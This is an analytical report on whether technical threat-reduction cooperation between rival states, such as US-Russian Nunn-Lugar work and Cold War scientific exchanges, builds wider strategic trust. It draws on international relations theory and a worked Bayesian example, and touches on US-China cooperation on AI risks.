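# Does technical threat-reduction cooperation between rivals build wider strategic trust?

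## What is threat-reduction cooperation, and what would count as strategic trust?

Threat-reduction cooperation is joint technical work by states to reduce a danger that none of them wants, such as the theft of nuclear material, an accidental missile launch or an epidemic. The best-known example began in 1991, when the Soviet Union was breaking up and the US Congress voted money to help secure and dismantle its weapons of mass destruction. The partners are often rivals that continue to arm against and spy on each other while their engineers work together.

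Advocates usually defend threat-reduction cooperation on the grounds that it removes dangers and builds trust. *Improving U.S.-Russian Nuclear Cooperation*, an article published in Issues in Science and Technology early in George W. Bush's presidency, makes both arguments. It lists the dangers removed, including more than 5,550 Russian warheads taken off deployment and more than 375 missile silos destroyed. It also says that constant contact among officials, officers and scientists had created "a relationship of trust not thought possible during the Cold War", though it concedes that this benefit is hard to quantify.

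Whether a programme reduces a threat and whether it builds trust are separate claims that need separate evidence. A programme can meet all its technical goals, such as destroying missile silos, without building any trust between the two governments. A government that expects cooperation to build trust may pay for projects with little technical merit, or open sites it would otherwise keep closed. One that stops expecting trust may cancel work that was removing a real danger. The United States and China could make either mistake as they consider how to work together on the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI).

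### The work and its boundaries

Three other activities are easy to confuse with threat reduction. Arms control limits the forces that states may hold. An alliance is a promise of help, usually against a third state. Ordinary scientific exchange aims at knowledge and needs no particular danger to justify it.

In practice these distinctions are not always clear. The 1991 programme, Cooperative Threat Reduction (CTR), is also called Nunn-Lugar after its sponsors, Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. The American and Russian presidents signed its umbrella agreement in June 1992, partly to speed up the weapons cuts in the START I arms control treaty, according to the National Research Council's *Overcoming Impediments to U.S.-Russian Cooperation on Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2004), the report of a joint workshop. The partners also did not always agree on which dangers they shared. The United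 States paid to dismantle Russian ballistic-missile submarines. Russia increasingly wanted to scrap its far more numerous attack and cruise-missile submarines as well, but US officials saw no direct threat in idle boats of those types and would not fund the work. As a compromise, Russia could use the American equipment on them at its own expense.

Lab-to-lab cooperation is direct joint work between two countries' nuclear weapons laboratories. Unlike in the rest of CTR, scientists propose the projects and governments give permission. Much of what passes between the scientists is tacit knowledge, which people pick up by working together and cannot fully write down. Political scientists use the term "epistemic community" for a network of experts who share causal beliefs and policy aims and whose knowledge governments rely on.

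Track 1 talks are between governments, Track 2 talks are between unofficial experts, and Track 1.5 talks include both officials and outside experts. An incident channel is an agreed line for warning another government about a serious accident or event. Talks on any track may prepare for joint technical work or help it continue, but they do not themselves count as joint technical work.

### Trust, verification and shared interest

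A state trusts a rival when it accepts being vulnerable because of how it expects the rival to act. International relations scholars disagree about what that expectation rests on. Aaron Hoffman holds that one state trusts another when its interests depend on the other's conduct and it predicts that the other will at least do it no harm (discussed in Wheeler 2008). Andrew Kydd defines trust as a belief about the rival's preferences, namely that it would rather return cooperation than exploit it.

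Wheeler thought Kydd's account was too narrow. He drew on the philosopher Martin Hollis, who argued that a purely self-interested partner keeps a promise only until it has a better reason to break it. For Hollis, full trust includes expecting the other side to do what is right. Hoffman calls this the "fiduciary" approach (cited in Haukkala, van de Wetering and Vuorelma, *Trust in International Relations*, 2018).

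The thin version of trust is still the more useful one for distinguishing trust from its look-alikes, because it can be stated formally. Suppose a government is deciding whether to open a sensitive site to a rival's specialists. It gains *g* if the rival keeps faith, loses *l* if the rival exploits the visit, and gets nothing if it refuses. It estimates the probability that the rival will keep faith as *p*. Opening the site is worthwhile when *pg* is greater than (1 − *p*)*l*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *l*/(*g* + *l*). If the possible loss is nine times the gain, the government must be more than 90 per cent sure that the rival will keep faith. If the loss and gain are equal, it must be more than 50 per cent sure.

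The government might therefore open the site because it has more to gain, because it would lose less if its rival cheated, or because it thinks better of its rival. Inspections, audits and seals mainly reduce the loss, since they catch cheating before it does much harm. They can also deter cheating. They produce confidence in the checks, and that confidence lasts as long as the checks do.

Overlapping interest is harder to separate from trust because it raises *p* itself, though only on the matter where the interests overlap. American officials needed no faith in Russian goodwill to believe that Russia did not want its plutonium stolen. Strategic trust is a government's broader belief that a rival will not exploit it on core security matters, even where the rival could gain by doing so. A government shows this trust by being willing to accept vulnerability on those matters.

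Deborah Larson's work suggests why modest joint projects might produce such a change. In *Trust and Missed Opportunities in International Relations* (1997), Larson argued that states often fail to reach agreements that both would prefer to no agreement, because policymakers draw wrong conclusions about the other side's motives. She set out three explanations of trust and distrust. The rational explanation is that a prudent leader weighs the other side's reputation and its interest in keeping an agreement. The domestic explanation is that leaders promote distrust of a foreign enemy to justify their own rule or policies. The psychological explanation is that people who already distrust a rival dismiss its cooperative signals. One remedy she proposed is a series of step-by-step agreements that let each side test the other's good faith without risking much.

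In the arithmetic above, a small *l* lets a government begin cooperating while *p* is still low, then revise *p* in light of what happens. But a small stake is also a weak test, because a state that means to cheat later on something important gives up little by behaving well over fences and cameras. Theorists are therefore interested in costly signals, which are acts that an untrustworthy state would be unlikely to take and that therefore give the other side some evidence of trustworthiness.

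### From people to governments

Wheeler's later book, *Trusting Enemies* (2018), questions whether costly signals alone are enough to build trust, since the receiver decides what looks costly, and turns to personal relations between leaders. It distinguishes calculative trust, in which leaders judge the risk of harm and find it acceptable, from bonded trust, in which two leaders are so sure of each other that they stop calculating that risk. Wheeler's reply to critics in *Roundtable XI-4* (Jervis, Stein and colleagues, 2019) names two kinds of evidence for bonded trust: words on record that show a bond forming, and an absence of risk calculation between the two leaders. The second is very hard to observe. Only one of the book's three cases, the US–Soviet one, produced bonded trust.

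One of the critics, Janice Gross Stein, doubted that such a bond is needed. She pointed out that Anwar Sadat of Egypt and Menachem Begin of Israel disliked each other intensely, yet Sadat's 1977 visit to Jerusalem led most senior Israeli leaders to read his intentions correctly, and the peace that followed has lasted. Wheeler replied that Begin himself had not taken the visit as proof of peaceful intent, and that the treaty required American mediation.

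The more damaging criticism concerns how trust between two people becomes trust between two states, which Wheeler and his reviewers call the aggregation problem. Wheeler accepts that he has not solved it. In his own Indian–Pakistani case, the two prime ministers, Atal Bihari Vajpayee and Nawaz Sharif, came to trust each other, but Pakistan's army chief then wrecked their peace process by attacking India at Kargil. Van de Wetering's (2018) review of *Trusting Enemies* similarly found the bonds in the book fickle because other officials often disagreed with their leaders.

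If trust between heads of government has trouble spreading to their own ministries, trust between laboratory engineers is even harder to extend to their governments, because engineers do not command armies or sign treaties. This report therefore uses a separate term, participant trust, for trust among the scientists, officers and officials who do the joint work.

The US–Chinese relationship shows that extensive contact can coexist with distrust between leaders. *Addressing U.S.-China Strategic Distrust* (Lieberthal and Wang 2012) defines strategic distrust as a perception that the other side will pursue its key long-term goals through concerted harm to one's own core prospects and interests. "Strategic" here means long-term, and the distrust includes economic and political fears as well as military ones. Kenneth Lieberthal, an American specialist on China, wrote the account of Washington's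 view, and Wang Jisi, a Chinese specialist on the United States, wrote the account of Beijing's, with neither editing the other's work.

They counted more than sixty regular dialogues a year between agencies of the two governments, and ten face-to-face meetings between Presidents Hu and Obama by January 2012. Each side knew the other's positions well, but these contacts had not produced trust about long-term intentions, and distrust appeared to be growing. They added that governments can hold such doubts while sincerely trying to cooperate, so cooperation alone is poor evidence of trust. Distrust was also closer to being the accepted view in Beijing than in Washington, so a test of trust has to look at each capital separately.

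Their account is two insiders' informed judgement of elite opinion. It also covers dialogues of every kind, most of which presumably involved only talk, so it doesn't show whether joint technical work does better than talk.

### Four outcomes and how to recognise them

A joint project can have four results, each of which can occur without the next: the partners finish the task, the people who do the work come to trust each other, the cooperation survives a political shock, and the governments come to trust each other on other security matters.

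One can mostly tell whether a threat-reduction task is done by counting the warheads dismantled, buildings secured or infections prevented, but these counts are weak evidence of motives. A state may do the work for the money, for instance. The National Research Council reports that by the end of 2003 Russia had diluted more than 200 tonnes of weapons-grade uranium into reactor fuel under a 1993 agreement, and had earned about $4 billion from selling it.

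Participant trust shows in candour, above all when people volunteer their own side's weaknesses, and in contacts that continue after the funding stops. The usual evidence is testimony. American veterans of the lab-to-lab work describe friendships with Russian colleagues that "endure to this day" in *U.S.-Russian teamwork kept nuclear weapons safe*, published by CISAC, Stanford University's centre for international security. But people tend to speak well of their life's work, so what they did at the time is better evidence than what they remember feeling. The same veterans recall a Russian official who asked them in 1993 what to do when one can no longer count on people to obey the rules. He is unlikely to have raised this problem in his own nuclear complex with people he distrusted.

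Testing survival requires a shock from outside the project, such as a war, a round of sanctions or a hostile new government. The evidence is whether visits, payments and data sharing continue and whether the parties renew expiring agreements. Issues in Science and Technology reported that after the NATO bombing over Kosovo in 1999, Russia slowed or paused some low-level projects but ended none. The partners may have come to trust each other more broadly, or they may have protected the projects by keeping them separate from the rest of the relationship, which is called compartmentalisation.

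Strategic trust is the hardest of the four to establish, and the larger claims for threat reduction depend on it. It would involve spillover, the spread of cooperation or trust from one issue to others. It would be evidence of strategic trust if a government asked for lighter verification in another agreement, held back from a weapon it could afford to build, or granted access to sites that the original project never covered.

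Each of these can happen without trust. Better satellites can replace inspectors, a government may show restraint only because it is short of money, and it may grant access because it is paid to. Keating and Ruzicka, in *Trusting relationships in international politics*, reject the usual indicators of trust, including the calculated acceptance of vulnerability, and propose looking at how states hedge. Stiles, in *Trust and Hedging in International Relations*, did this for Europe's microstates and found that most of them agree only to arrangements with opt-out clauses, a large say in joint decisions and expiry dates. The strongest evidence of strategic trust would therefore be a government giving up such a hedge when it could have kept it. The change should also come after the joint work, with some sign that the work contributed to it.

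Stricter demands for verification count as evidence against trust. After a decade of joint work, verification inside the project was getting heavier. By the early 2000s US officials had become more rigid about access to Russian facilities, and Russian officials were resisting, arguing that the visits helped American spies and that Russian specialists saw less in return. Part of the American pressure came from Congress, which wanted proof that the money was well spent, so the dispute is only partly a measure of distrust.

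The complaints that Lieberthal and Wang collected suggest what would count as strategic trust between Washington and Beijing. China's military objected to American surveillance flights and patrols close to its coast, and American officers worried about the secrecy of Chinese military plans and doctrine. If either government eased one of these practices without an equal concession in return, that would be strong evidence of trust. So would mutual restraint in deploying especially destabilising weapons, which Lieberthal and Wang hoped might result from sustained talks between top leaders and their militaries.

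## Why would technical work be expected to spread into political trust?

Three theories of international cooperation give reasons to expect technical work to change political relations. David Mitrany developed functionalism from wartime plans for the post-war economy. Ernst Haas developed neofunctionalism from the first years of West European integration. Haas's son Peter developed the idea of epistemic communities with colleagues who studied subjects including whaling, bank regulation and the ozone layer. None of the three set out mainly to explain how enemies come to trust each other, so their theories have to be extended somewhat to apply to rivals.

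### Functionalism

Mitrany, a Romanian-born political scientist who worked in London, published the pamphlet *A Working Peace System* in 1943. Many of his contemporaries hoped to prevent another war by joining states in a federation, but Mitrany thought a federation would repeat the faults of the state on a larger scale. He also doubted legal pacts such as the League of Nations, because members cared less about enforcing them than about their immediate national interests, as Rosenboim explains in *From the Private to the Public and Back Again* (2013).

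Mitrany proposed starting with needs that people in different countries share and that no government can meet alone, such as transport or currency exchange. Governments would create an agency for each need, with authority over that function only. Officials and users would get used to working across the border and come to depend on the service. Frontiers would then matter less, and a government that went to war would cut off services its own citizens relied on. He admired the Tennessee Valley Authority, an American agency created in the 1930s that managed a river basin across several states without redrawing their borders.

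Technical cooperation can spread into political trust only if people can agree on what they need, an agency can supply it without first settling larger disputes, and the public notices the benefit. Threat-reduction cooperation meets the first condition reasonably well, since neither Washington nor Moscow wanted plutonium to go missing. It does badly on the last because the public doesn't notice a prevented warhead theft as it would a new railway, and much of the work is secret.

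According to Rosenboim, Mitrany wanted institutions to grow out of practical necessities rather than goals such as peace and security. He thought the state was too weak in social welfare and too strong in warfare and propaganda. Threat reduction starts inside the weapons complex, where he expected the least progress, so its failure to build political trust would be only weak evidence against his theory.

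*Que reste-t-il du fonctionnalisme international?* ("What remains of international functionalism?") makes a broader criticism. It finds Mitrany's work still topical but argues that he saw states as more rational than they are and put too much faith in common needs, and so implied that debates among experts can settle political conflicts. Mitrany's admirers nevertheless included Hans Morgenthau, the leading American realist of his day, who recommended the pamphlet to others and wrote the introduction to a new edition in 1966.

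### Neofunctionalism and spillover

Ernst Haas's *The Uniting of Europe* (1958) studied the European Coal and Steel Community, which France, West Germany and four other countries had set up a few years earlier. The Community's High Authority could make decisions that bound the member countries. Haas kept Mitrany's idea that integration could begin with a narrow task but dropped the belief that the task would stay separate from politics. In his account, cooperation spread because companies, trade unions, parties and officials pursued their own interests.

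He described two main ways this happened. In functional spillover, work on one problem runs into another. A common market in coal works badly if railways charge more to carry foreign coal, so a joint policy on coal creates pressure for a joint policy on freight rates. In political spillover, interest groups notice that a new body is taking decisions that affect them. They lobby it, form alliances across borders and gradually shift some of their expectations and loyalties towards it. The High Authority could help by proposing bargains that gave every member something.

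In a 1961 article, Haas listed three conditions that favoured this process: industrial economies, pluralist societies with well-organised interest groups, and broadly similar political ideologies. He expected much less from the United Nations, whose members differed widely on all three.

Rival states usually lack most of these conditions. No common authority could outvote the United States or the Soviet Union, and the Soviet Union had no independent unions or business associations. The nearest equivalents in threat-reduction work are the laboratories and contractors that benefit from a project and press their own governments to continue it. Functional spillover can still occur on a small scale. A fence around a plutonium store is of little use without a reliable count of what is inside, so a project on fences may grow into one on accounting. But this only extends the work to a related technical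 task and does not change the political relationship.

Haas himself came to doubt the theory. In 1965 President Charles de Gaulle of France withdrew his ministers from the European Communities' Council for about six months, in a dispute over farm finance and the powers of the common institutions. In 1967 Haas wrote that integration built only on practical interests was frail and that leaders with larger political aims could reverse it. By 1975 he was calling regional integration theory obsolescent. A joint project between rivals has far less protection than Western Europe had in 1965, when one national leader could still halt much of the Communities' business despite a common court, a common executive and years of joint administration.

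### Epistemic communities

Expert networks are a more plausible route to political trust between rivals because they need neither a common authority nor free trade unions. Peter Haas (1992), in the *Introduction* to a special issue of *International Organization*, wrote that members of such a network, or epistemic community, share values, beliefs about cause and effect, tests for valid knowledge, and a policy project.

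Officials turn to specialists when they cannot estimate a problem's consequences, or when success depends on what other states do. If the specialists agree, their account of cause and effect shapes how officials see their country's interests. Some specialists take jobs in ministries and international secretariats, which makes their influence more lasting. Policies converge when this happens in several countries, or when one government persuades the others. Cooperation may then continue even after the balance of power that first supported it has changed.

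For experts to influence policy, officials must be unsure what to do, and the experts must agree with each other and be heard. It also helps if politicians are not already fighting over the subject. Peter Haas pointed to John Ikenberry's study of the post-war economic settlement, which suggested that expert agreement was possible only in areas outside political dispute. Haas also accepted that the international distribution of power strongly limits how far states follow expert advice. These conditions are harder to meet between security rivals, because they keep their best data secret and an authoritarian government can punish experts who disagree with it.

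Peter Haas wrote that the information officials need from such a community describes social or physical processes and the likely results of acting on them. He expressly excluded guesses about other states' intentions, but strategic trust is a belief about those intentions. Experts might convince two governments that a certain weapon is dangerous to both without changing what either government thinks of the other. Haas's causal chain ends in coordinated policy, so anyone who expects it to produce trust has to explain how.

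The research on these communities also gives little idea of how often they succeed. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, found that the concept had developed little since 1992 and that most studies looked at groups of scientists in single cases. A case selected for its success does not show how often governments ignored experts who agreed.

### How an American idea reached the ABM Treaty

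The theory's best-known application to nuclear rivals concerns the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited American and Soviet defences against long-range missiles. Adler (1992) argued in *The emergence of cooperation* that American experts developed the idea behind the treaty and that the idea then spread to the Soviet Union.

He began with the fact that nobody had fought a war in which both sides had nuclear weapons, so leaders had to rely on theories and abstract models of how one might start. In the 1950s and early 1960s, a group of American experts supplied them. Some worked at the RAND Corporation, a research institute with close ties to the US Air Force, where Albert Wohlstetter's studies made the vulnerability of bombers and missiles a central worry. Others were economists such as Thomas Schelling, who used game theory to analyse deterrence. A third group were scientists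 who advised the White House. One of them, Jerome Wiesner, had directed the staff of a government study of defence against nuclear attack, and the study convinced him that no defence could really protect the American people.

The experts' most surprising conclusion was that defending one's own country could make war more likely. Suppose two countries have 1,000 missiles each, and one could destroy 900 of the other's in a surprise attack. If that country also had a defence that could stop 100 missiles, the defence would be almost useless against a full attack by 1,000, but it could stop all 100 that survived the surprise attack. Such a defence therefore makes striking first more attractive, and the other country, seeing this, has reason to build more missiles or strike first. If both countries leave themselves open to retaliation, neither gains by attacking.

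Adler found that the arms controllers were a collection of factions, held together by common ground against their rivals. Some rivals thought nuclear weapons were usable in war, while others wanted complete disarmament. The arms controllers brought their ideas into official policy through advisory posts and government jobs, and the US government eventually made those ideas the basis for negotiations.

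The ideas reached Moscow partly through the Pugwash conferences, private meetings of scientists from both blocs that began in 1957. At the 1964 conference in India, two Americans, the electrical engineer Jack Ruina and the physicist Murray Gell-Mann, argued that missile defences would speed up the arms race. Their Soviet colleagues were mostly unconvinced. At a summit in 1967, the US defence secretary, Robert McNamara, made much the same case to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, who replied that defence was moral and attack immoral. Yet when the United States proposed very low limits on missile defences in April 1970, the Soviet government accepted the principle at once.

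Adler saw this as a kind of evolution in which experts produced an idea, one government selected it, and it spread to another country and survived in a treaty. This differs from the usual picture of a transnational community because the shared beliefs formed in one country before experts in the other adopted them.

### Cost, Congress and advantage

Historians of the Nixon administration give a less flattering account of the treaty. Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, traced it to a bargain between American officials who wanted stability and others who wanted an advantage over the Soviet Union.

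Defence Secretary Melvin Laird and his deputy, David Packard, belonged to the second camp. They believed American electronics and computing would produce a much better defensive system than anything the Soviets could build, and they wanted to deploy one called Safeguard at a dozen sites. Secretary of State William Rogers and Gerard Smith, the head of the US arms control agency, wanted to stop such systems. In August 1969 funding for the first phase of Safeguard passed the Senate only on the vice-president's casting vote. Laird and Packard concluded that Congress would not pay for the full system any time soon, so they began to favour strict limits that would hold the Soviet Union to the level Congress would allow the United States.

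Their later behaviour suggests that they had not accepted the theory of stability. When Congress seemed readier to pay for more sites, the Defence Department asked for four American sites to one Soviet site, then proposed a new American system with thousands of interceptors. President Richard Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger decided that Moscow would accept only equal numbers, and the treaty gave each side two sites. It also left the United States free to test some systems and continue research. Either party could withdraw if its "supreme interests" were at risk, a clause that Soviet negotiators had thought unnecessary. The United States used it to leave the treaty in 2002.

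*What History Can Teach* (Cameron, 2020) puts more weight on Nixon's political troubles. The Vietnam War had turned many Americans against the costs of containing communism, and by late 1970 Nixon had little to show for his diplomacy with Hanoi, Moscow or Beijing. He sped up the arms talks because he needed a success. He privately shared many of his critics' doubts about the result, but he defended it to Congress in the language of the arms controllers. Meanwhile, his administration pressed ahead with multiple-warhead missiles and with work on a new land-based missile, submarine-launched missile and bomber.

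It is hard to tell whether Soviet leaders were persuaded by Schelling's theory or feared losing a race in missile defences. Cameron describes missile defence as the area of greatest Soviet concern, and Soviet negotiators pressed for limits on technologically advanced American systems. A government that expected to lose such a race would want to stop it whether or not it accepted the theory. Kosygin's refusal in 1967 and the acceptance in 1970 fit both explanations, and Maurer warns that historians have few Soviet documents to help them choose between the two.

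These accounts weaken Adler's explanation of when the two governments signed more than his explanation of what they signed. Laird and Packard could turn to strict limits partly because Smith's agency was already arguing for them. The domestic opposition was not independent of the experts either. Senators attacked Safeguard as unworkable as well as expensive, and they could draw on physicists such as Hans Bethe and Richard Garwin, who had published a technical critique of missile defence in Scientific American in 1968. The experts probably had much of their influence through Congress and public argument, channels that a closed political system would not have offered them.

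### Agreeing about stability without trusting each other

The treaty does not meet the test for strategic trust, even though each country agreed to leave most of its territory undefended. Strategic trust means expecting a rival to hold back even where it could gain by exploiting you. Under the theory of stability, neither side could gain by attacking, because an attack would be suicidal. Each could therefore expect the other to hold back while believing the worst about its motives. The two governments also gave up little real safety, because neither knew how to build a defence that would stop a full attack.

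The terms of the treaty support the same conclusion. They included a right to withdraw, which is one of the hedges Stiles found in the agreements of Europe's microstates. Each party checked compliance with satellites and other means of its own, and both continued to improve their offensive weapons.

A shared understanding of stability is still valuable. It helps each government predict which deployments will alarm the other, and it gives negotiators a common vocabulary. It can also outlast a bad period in relations because it does not depend on goodwill. These benefits are good reasons for experts from rival countries to talk, but they do not show that such talks produce trust.

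### Scientists with access to Soviet leaders

Matthew Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* (1999) offers better evidence that contact between experts can change a rival's security policy. He studied Soviet and Western scientists, doctors and disarmament campaigners over several decades of debate about nuclear testing, missile defence and conventional forces. He concluded that they had considerable influence on Soviet policy, especially under Mikhail Gorbachev.

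The talks on nuclear testing show how long this could take. Negotiators had argued since the late 1950s over whether instruments could tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake. The United States wanted monitoring and inspections on Soviet soil, but Soviet officials suspected spying. In 1962, American and Soviet scientists at a Pugwash meeting suggested a compromise using sealed, automatic seismic stations that would need no foreign staff. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered to accept three stations and up to three inspections a year, but Washington wanted at least seven inspections. The 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty therefore did not ban underground testing.

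The idea of seismic stations inside the Soviet Union returned in the 1980s. Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests in August 1985 and invited the United States to do the same, but the Reagan administration refused, arguing in part that it could not verify a ban. In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, a private American environmental group, signed an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences. American seismologists would set up three stations around the Soviet test site near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, and Soviet scientists would have three near the American site in Nevada. The first American instruments were running in Kazakhstan by July, giving a private group a kind of access that US governments had sought for more than twenty years.

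Evangelista explained this success largely by the structure of the Soviet state. Outsiders had few ways into such a closed, centralised system, but if they reached the leader, he could turn their advice into policy with little interference. The physicist Yevgeny Velikhov, a vice-president of the Academy, was both the Americans' partner and an adviser to Gorbachev. In the United States, scientists could reach Congress and the press much more easily, but they had to compete with many other groups. As the Soviet system opened up after 1989, foreign and Soviet campaigners could promote their views more freely but found it harder to turn them into policy, because Gorbachev no longer controlled policy in the same way.

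Allowing the stations was a fairly credible signal, since Soviet leaders had long treated such access as a cover for espionage. But the stations also served Gorbachev's purposes by undercutting the American argument that no one could verify a test ban. When the Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987, it required the Americans to switch off their instruments during its tests. The US government did not join the moratorium. In 1988 the two governments jointly measured nuclear explosions at both test sites in the Joint Verification Experiment, but that was an agreement to check each other more closely.

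Gorbachev's change of position on missile defence comes closer to showing strategic trust. He had refused to conclude major arms cuts unless the United States accepted limits on the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's missile defence programme. Velikhov and other Soviet scientists, who knew the American technical debate well, argued that the Soviet Union could defeat such a system cheaply with countermeasures. In February 1987 the physicist Andrei Sakharov, recently released from internal exile, publicly urged Gorbachev to stop making arms cuts depend on it. Later that month Gorbachev dropped the condition for a treaty on intermediate-range missiles. He gave up a safeguard he could have kept, but the scientists had mainly told him that the American system would not work, so his decision shows more confidence in Soviet countermeasures than in American intentions.

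### Does peace have to come first?

Critics of functionalism argue that technical and political questions cannot be separated, and that states cooperate because their relations have already improved. The history of nuclear testing offers some support for both points.

In 1958 experts from East and West met in Geneva to design a system for detecting nuclear tests. They agreed on a worldwide network of about 180 control posts. This looked like a technical success until new American data suggested that the network would miss more explosions than the experts had thought. The United States wanted to reopen the question, and the Soviet Union suspected a political manoeuvre. Even when seismologists can estimate how many small explosions a network will miss, governments still have to decide how many they will tolerate, and their answer depends on how much they distrust each other.

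The timing of the 1963 treaty also supports the critics. Cameron, drawing on the historian Marc Trachtenberg, attributes it to the Cuban missile crisis and the dispute over Germany. Khrushchev's failure in Cuba had persuaded him that confrontation would not work. Both superpowers wanted to keep West Germany from acquiring nuclear weapons, and a ban on atmospheric tests would make it harder for any country without such weapons to develop them. Scientists had been discussing test bans for years, but the governments reached agreement when their political interests changed. The 1986 stations also followed a political change, since Gorbachev had taken power and stopped testing before the American seismologists arrived.

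Functionalists can reply that Mitrany never expected technical work to be free of politics. He wanted governments to start with functions where the common interest was clear and to extend the work gradually, leaving the hardest disputes until they mattered less. That answer is reasonable for railways and currencies but less convincing for nuclear weapons, where even the first step may expose a secret.

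Proponents can also point out that rivals need only recognise the same danger to cooperate, even when relations are hostile. Pugwash began during the Cold War and continued through the Berlin and Cuban crises. When Gorbachev wanted to show that a test ban was verifiable, scientists on both sides already knew the technical problem, and some of them knew each other. Without that preparation, he might still have changed Soviet policy, but he would probably have had fewer workable proposals and taken longer to act on them.

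On this evidence, political change largely determines when rivals cooperate on security, while earlier technical contact affects what they can do once they are willing. A stronger functionalist claim would need a case in which technical work came first and helped bring about the political change. Advocates most often suggest Argentina and Brazil, which opened their nuclear programmes to each other.

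## Why might trust stay inside the joint project?

Engineers from rival states can work well together for years while their governments go on distrusting each other. Sceptics can point to three barriers to wider trust. Each side learns little about the other's motives from a project that benefits both. People who come to trust their foreign colleagues may not extend that trust to their colleagues' country. And scientists do not set strategy, while the officials who do may deliberately keep joint projects separate from the rest of the relationship.

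### What joining a project reveals

If a rival agrees to help a government guard plutonium against theft, the government learns almost nothing about the rival's wider intentions. A rival that wants a lasting peace and one that plans to attack a neighbour next year would both agree, because neither wants terrorists to build a bomb.

Andrew Kydd modeled the logic in an article, *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000), and a book, *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005). Each of two states is either trustworthy or untrustworthy, and knows its own type but not the other's. A trustworthy state would rather return cooperation than exploit it, while an untrustworthy state would rather exploit it. Both types do worst when they cooperate and the other side cheats. The states interact twice, and each sees the other's first choice before making its second.

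An untrustworthy state may behave well in the first round so that its rival will take a bigger risk in the second. If little is at stake in the first round, an untrustworthy state gives up almost nothing by cooperating, so its rival learns almost nothing from its good behaviour. If a great deal is at stake, even a trustworthy state will not risk cooperating with a rival it doubts. At some stakes in between, a trustworthy state will take the risk but an untrustworthy one would rather cheat at once. Cooperation at those stakes is therefore evidence of trustworthiness, or a "costly signal". Kydd found that reassurance can work if trustworthy states are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for the sake of mutual cooperation.

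Kydd concluded that such a range exists however little the two states trust each other at the start. Offensive realists, who think states must assume the worst about their rivals, doubt that it exists in practice. In *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, Yoder and Haynes (2020) tested the model on 321 people, almost all undergraduates. In the second round, a trustworthy player earned $1 if both players cooperated and 67 cents for exploiting a cooperative partner. For an untrustworthy player, these amounts were reversed. Both types earned 33 cents if neither player cooperated, and nothing for cooperating with a partner who did not. First-round payments ranged from a fifth of these amounts to double.

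With these payoffs, the right stakes can be hard to find. If each player has a one-in-three chance of being trustworthy, perfectly rational players reveal whether they are trustworthy only when the first round is worth between two thirds and twice as much as the second. If the chance is one in ten, the range shrinks to between 20 and 25 per cent of the second round's value. The range never disappears, as Kydd said, but two deeply distrustful governments would have to judge the size of their first step very precisely.

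The students behaved roughly as the theory predicts. Each player's partner had a one-third, one-half or two-thirds chance of being trustworthy. When the first round was worth a fifth of the second, trustworthy players made less than 60 per cent of the cooperative first moves. When it was worth twice as much, they made nearly 85 per cent. Pairs of trustworthy players were most likely to cooperate at moderate stakes, but even then 60 to 80 per cent of them failed to do so when initial trust was low. Students playing for a dollar in a laboratory are a poor substitute for a national security council, though they had no history of war or espionage to overcome.

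### A worked example

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief from new evidence, shows how much each kind of act should change a government's beliefs. The numbers here are for a hypothetical pair of states.

Suppose the government starts with a belief of 0.30 that its rival is trustworthy. It thinks a trustworthy rival would join a safe project with probability 0.95, and an untrustworthy one with probability 0.90. If the rival joins, the new belief is

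(0.30 × 0.95) / (0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.90) = 0.285 / 0.915 = 0.31.

Suppose the rival could also make a sacrifice, such as opening a secret site or dismantling a weapon it could have kept. A trustworthy rival would do this with probability 0.80 and an untrustworthy one with probability 0.20. The same formula gives the other results.

| What the rival does | Probability if trustworthy | Probability if untrustworthy | Belief afterwards |
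|---|---|---|---|
| Joins the safe project | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.31 |
| Refuses the safe project | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| Takes one costly act | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| Takes two independent costly acts | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.87 |

Whether these changes matter depends on the government's next decision. Suppose it is considering a risky form of cooperation that brings a gain of 3 if the rival cooperates too and a loss of 6 if the rival exploits it, while abstaining brings 0. By the same rule as for opening a sensitive site, cooperating is worthwhile only if the government's belief is above 6/(3 + 6), or two thirds. The safe project leaves the belief far below that level. One costly act raises it close to two thirds, and two raise it well above.

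Refusing the safe project lowers trust much more than joining raises it, because the government already expected the rival to join. With these numbers, a rival would have to join 13 safe projects to make up for one refusal. It would have to join 29 to raise the belief from 0.30 to above two thirds, and even that assumes each decision is independent evidence. A state that joins one project for the money will probably join the next for the same reason, so the later decisions add even less.

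Leaving a project can damage trust in the same way as refusing to join. The partner may suspect bad intentions when a state gives up work that benefits it, but there are often other possible reasons, such as a budget cut, a new minister or a fear of spies. If these reasons make a trustworthy state as likely to leave as an untrustworthy one, the departure should not change the partner's belief about the state. A government that has to withdraw therefore does better to explain why, although the partner may not believe it. Starting a project to build goodwill is also risky if the government may not be able to keep it going.

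How much an act such as opening the secret site should raise trust depends on probabilities that officials are likely to dispute. A sceptic might say that an untrustworthy rival would open the site with probability 0.60, perhaps because it has already moved anything important. The estimated probability that the rival is trustworthy would then rise only to 0.36. Two officials can therefore see the same event, reason correctly and still disagree about whether to trust the rival.

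Kydd argues that most Cold War mistrust was justified because the Soviet Union was not trustworthy. If so, the fact that a joint project left American suspicions intact does not mean it failed.

### What the model leaves out

Kydd's two types are fixed, but governments change their aims. Leaders lose office, and officials may come to value a relationship they once saw only as useful. Yoder and Haynes model this possibility in a later paper, *Endogenous preferences, credible signaling, and the security dilemma* (2025), in which cooperating with a rival can change what the rival wants. A well-meaning state then has a reason to cooperate first, and even to continue for a while after an unfriendly response, in the hope of winning the other side over. Yoder and Haynes connect this result to the debate about American "engagement" with China. Such a policy can be reasonable even if joining a project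 reveals nothing about the rival's present motives, but only if the project changes people who influence policy.

The model also assumes that each state has a single type across all issues, but a real government's years of good behaviour in preventing nuclear theft may be weak evidence of how it will treat its neighbours' borders.

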